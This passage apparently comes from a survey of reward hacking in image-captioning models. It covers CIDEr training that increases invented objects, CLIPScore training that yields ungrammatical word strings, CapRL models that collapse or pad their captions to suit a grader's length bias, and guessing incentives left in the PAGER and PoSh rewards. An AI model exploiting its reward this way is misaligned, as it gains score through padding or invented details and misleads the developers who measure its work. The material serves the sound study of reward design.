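CIDEr rose for all five models, while hallucination rose for three, stayed the same for one and fell for one. The three that hallucinated more after training could focus on different parts of the picture, and they had hallucinated least to begin with. TopDown had the largest increase in both CIDEr and hallucination.

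The rate also depends on how a model searches for its final caption. These results come from beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial captions at each step. When Att2In kept only one, its rate after CIDEr training was 10.8% instead of 12.2%, no higher than its best rate with ordinary training.

Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr doesn't penalise invented objects enough. If mentioning a table raises the score by 0.3 when the references include one and lowers it by 0.1 when they don't, a model raises its average score by mentioning a table whenever the chance of a match is above 25%. Nearly all the models invented dining tables more often than any other object, frequently after words such as "sitting". Rohrbach and colleagues measured the increase in hallucination, but this explanation for it is a hypothesis.

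A different training method, which rewarded a model for captions that another network could not tell from human ones, had the opposite effect. CIDEr fell from 100.4 to 79.3, and the share of captions with an invented object fell from 10.7% to 8.2%. Human judges in an earlier study had found the two sets of captions comparable in quality.

*Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) also reports that self-critical training raised caption metrics and increased hallucination. It describes training on CIDEr after ordinary training as common practice. The practice continued until at least 2024, when *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) used CIDEr as the reward, with the average score of several sampled captions as the baseline.

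### Training on similarity to the image

A model trained on CLIPScore can raise its score by mentioning details that reference writers left out. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) compares this reward with CIDEr on the same captioning model. For a picture of an airport, the model trained on CIDEr wrote "a window of an airport with planes on the runway". The model trained on CLIPScore mentioned rows of planes and fog, but ended its caption with "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn".

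Because CLIP learned little grammar, the easiest way for a model to raise its CLIPScore is to string together words that suit the picture. The researchers found repeated words and broken sentences in the model's captions. The table shows how the scores changed. "Picture found" is how often a CLIP model, given a caption, ranked the right picture first.

| Training | CIDEr | CLIPScore | Picture found |
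|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 110.3 | 0.758 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9% |
| CLIPScore | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5% |
| CLIPScore and grammar | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8% |

The broken captions identified their pictures more often than human captions did (29.5%). A developer who used this second test to check the training would have missed the problem, because the test and the reward both relied on CLIP. But the broken captions did contain more information. They included 20.8% of the words people used to describe the background, compared with 13.1% for the model trained on CIDEr.

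To repair the grammar, the researchers repeated, removed, inserted, swapped or shuffled words in reference captions. They trained an addition to CLIP to distinguish these damaged captions from the originals, then used the reward

reward = 2 × CLIPScore + probability that the caption is grammatical

People preferred the resulting captions in 51.0% of comparisons and the CIDEr-trained model's captions in 30.8%. The rest were ties. The test covered only 50 pictures, but it suggests that CLIP similarity can be a useful reward if something else keeps the captions grammatical.

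### Training on a grader's score, or on answers to questions

A model trained to raise its score from a model grader can exploit the grader's bias toward short or long answers. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-3B with two different graders. UnifiedReward, which had learned mostly from short captions, gave them higher scores, and the model's captions kept shrinking until it wrote only ":description". The other grader, Qwen2.5-VL-3B itself, gave long answers higher scores, and the model learned to add long passages unrelated to the picture.

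CapRL replaces the grader's opinion with a question test like CaptionQA's. A large VLM writes the questions, and a smaller one keeps only those that it answers correctly with the picture and incorrectly without it. A language model then answers them from the description, and

reward = correct answers / questions asked

The model being trained doesn't see the questions, so it has to describe whatever someone might ask about. One question per picture worked nearly as well as three.

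Xing and colleagues also tested the models on questions from other collections, again answered from the descriptions alone. The original model's descriptions led to correct answers 39.9% of the time on average. Training with UnifiedReward lowered this to 38.4%, while training with the grader that preferred long answers raised it to 42.5%. CapRL raised it to 48.3%, matching a model 24 times the size. The padded descriptions beat the originals because the test doesn't subtract points for irrelevant text.

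The test favours CapRL because it closely resembles the reward and uses a version of the same language model to answer. Using the descriptions as training data gives more independent evidence. When CapRL's model rewrote the captions for an existing collection of images, a VLM trained on the new captions averaged 58.7 across 12 benchmarks, compared with 56.7 for one trained on the old captions. This shows that the descriptions are useful for training models, but not that people would prefer to read them.

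CapRL's reward has no penalty for length, so the easiest way to raise it is to write more and cover more possible questions. As in CapProbe, false statements lower the score only if they lead to a wrong answer. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents padding as a risk to prevent and adds a bonus for brevity. A description earns the full bonus up to 2,048 tokens and none beyond 3,072. Both limits are well above the average length of the descriptions in CapProbe.

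*Where Do Long Captions Fail?* provides some evidence that CapRL's descriptions become less dense. On 400 pictures from ImageInWords, a CapRL model averaged 475 tokens per description and 3.20 facts per 100 tokens, while the comparable untrained model averaged 257 tokens and 5.46 facts. Multiplying these averages gives about 15 facts per description with CapRL and 14 without it, although the CapRL descriptions are nearly twice as long. On DOCCI, the same calculation gives 15 and 12. Density tends to fall with length anyway, so the drop doesn't prove that the CapRL model is padding its descriptions.

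### Training on PoSh

PoSh checks a description's objects, attributes and relations against a reference. Ananthram and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 artworks with museum descriptions, and trained a second copy by supervised fine-tuning on the same works. Seven graduate students in language processing compared the two models' descriptions of 40 other works on a scale from -2 to 2, where a positive number favours the model trained with PoSh.

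| Quality | Average score | Agreement between raters (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | -0.243 | 0.235 |
| Omissions | +0.432 | 0.464 |
| Overall | +0.135 | 0.184 |

Training on PoSh therefore led to more mistakes but fewer omissions, and the students slightly preferred the result overall. The evidence is strongest for omissions. If the individual verdicts had a standard deviation of 1, an average over 40 pairs would have a standard error of about 0.16, which would put the result for omissions 2.7 standard errors from zero, the result for mistakes 1.5, and the overall preference less than one. Agreement was also lowest on overall quality, but it was measured on only five works.

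The easiest way to raise a PoSh score is probably to guess at details that museum descriptions usually include, such as clothing, posture and gaze. A correct guess removes an omission, while a wrong one adds only one error among many statements. Guessing would therefore produce more mistakes and fewer omissions, but so could a real attempt to describe the image in more detail. Ananthram and colleagues did not test which explanation is right.

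### PAGER

PAGER, from *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, is meant to block several shortcuts at once. Its reward is the sum of four parts, based on a list of weighted claims from a reference description. W is the total weight of those claims.

- **Coverage:** (weight of supported claims − 0.5 × weight of contradicted claims) / W
- **Detail in the middle:** 0.3 × weight of supported claims about visual details and interactions in the middle half of the description / W
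- **Generic endings:** −0.2 × share of generic sentences in the last quarter
- **Length:** −0.05 × log(1 + characters over budget), where the budget is 512 characters plus 100 for each claim in the reference

The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B on this reward and repeated their study of where errors occur. The first row of results shows how much more common contradictions were in the middle half than in the first quarter. The next three rows cover the last quarter.

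| Measure | Untrained | CapRL | PAGER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra contradictions in the middle (percentage points) | 9.6 | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Supported sentences at the end | 29.0% | 39.5% | 43.6% |
| Contradicted sentences at the end | 29.8% | 28.3% | 23.5% |
| Generic sentences at the end | 41.2% | 32.2% | 32.9% |

The model that judged claims during training also produced these results, so PAGER could have learned to exploit that judge's mistakes. A different judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, found similar improvements, which makes this less likely. But both judges used the same references and could make the same mistakes.

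Gains were smaller on other metrics. On the ImageInWords pictures, CAPTURE rose only from 0.638 to 0.642, and DCScore rose from 0.507 to 0.526, below CapRL's 0.552. PAGER's descriptions were 60% longer than the untrained model's but, by the calculation used for CapRL, contained about the same number of facts. The volunteers who preferred PAGER's captions compared them with those of CapRL and a fine-tuned model, not with the untrained model's.

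The researchers saw two shortcuts while developing the reward. When they rewarded coverage alone, the model repeated or reworded details with high weights, so they added the length budget. When they replaced the separate rewards for the middle and end with a single one that grew towards the end, generic sentences in the last quarter fell to 30.7%, but contradictions rose to 29.1%, apparently because the model had replaced some vague remarks with false details.

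A model can still gain by guessing under the final reward. A supported claim adds twice as much as a contradicted one subtracts, so guessing about something in the reference raises the expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above one in three. Inventing something that the reference doesn't mention is even less risky, because it contradicts no claim and a sentence with a concrete detail doesn't count as generic during training.

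The volunteers also checked PAGER's closing sentences that matched nothing in the reference. They found 5% of the sampled sentences false, against 4% for the untrained model, a difference well within the margin of error. A model might still raise its score by inventing details the reference doesn't mention, but the researchers did not clearly observe this. There are some signs of formulaic writing, as the wording of the final sentences became slightly more alike across pictures. For example, one description of an arcade machine ends with "All visible text is legible and transcribed as shown."
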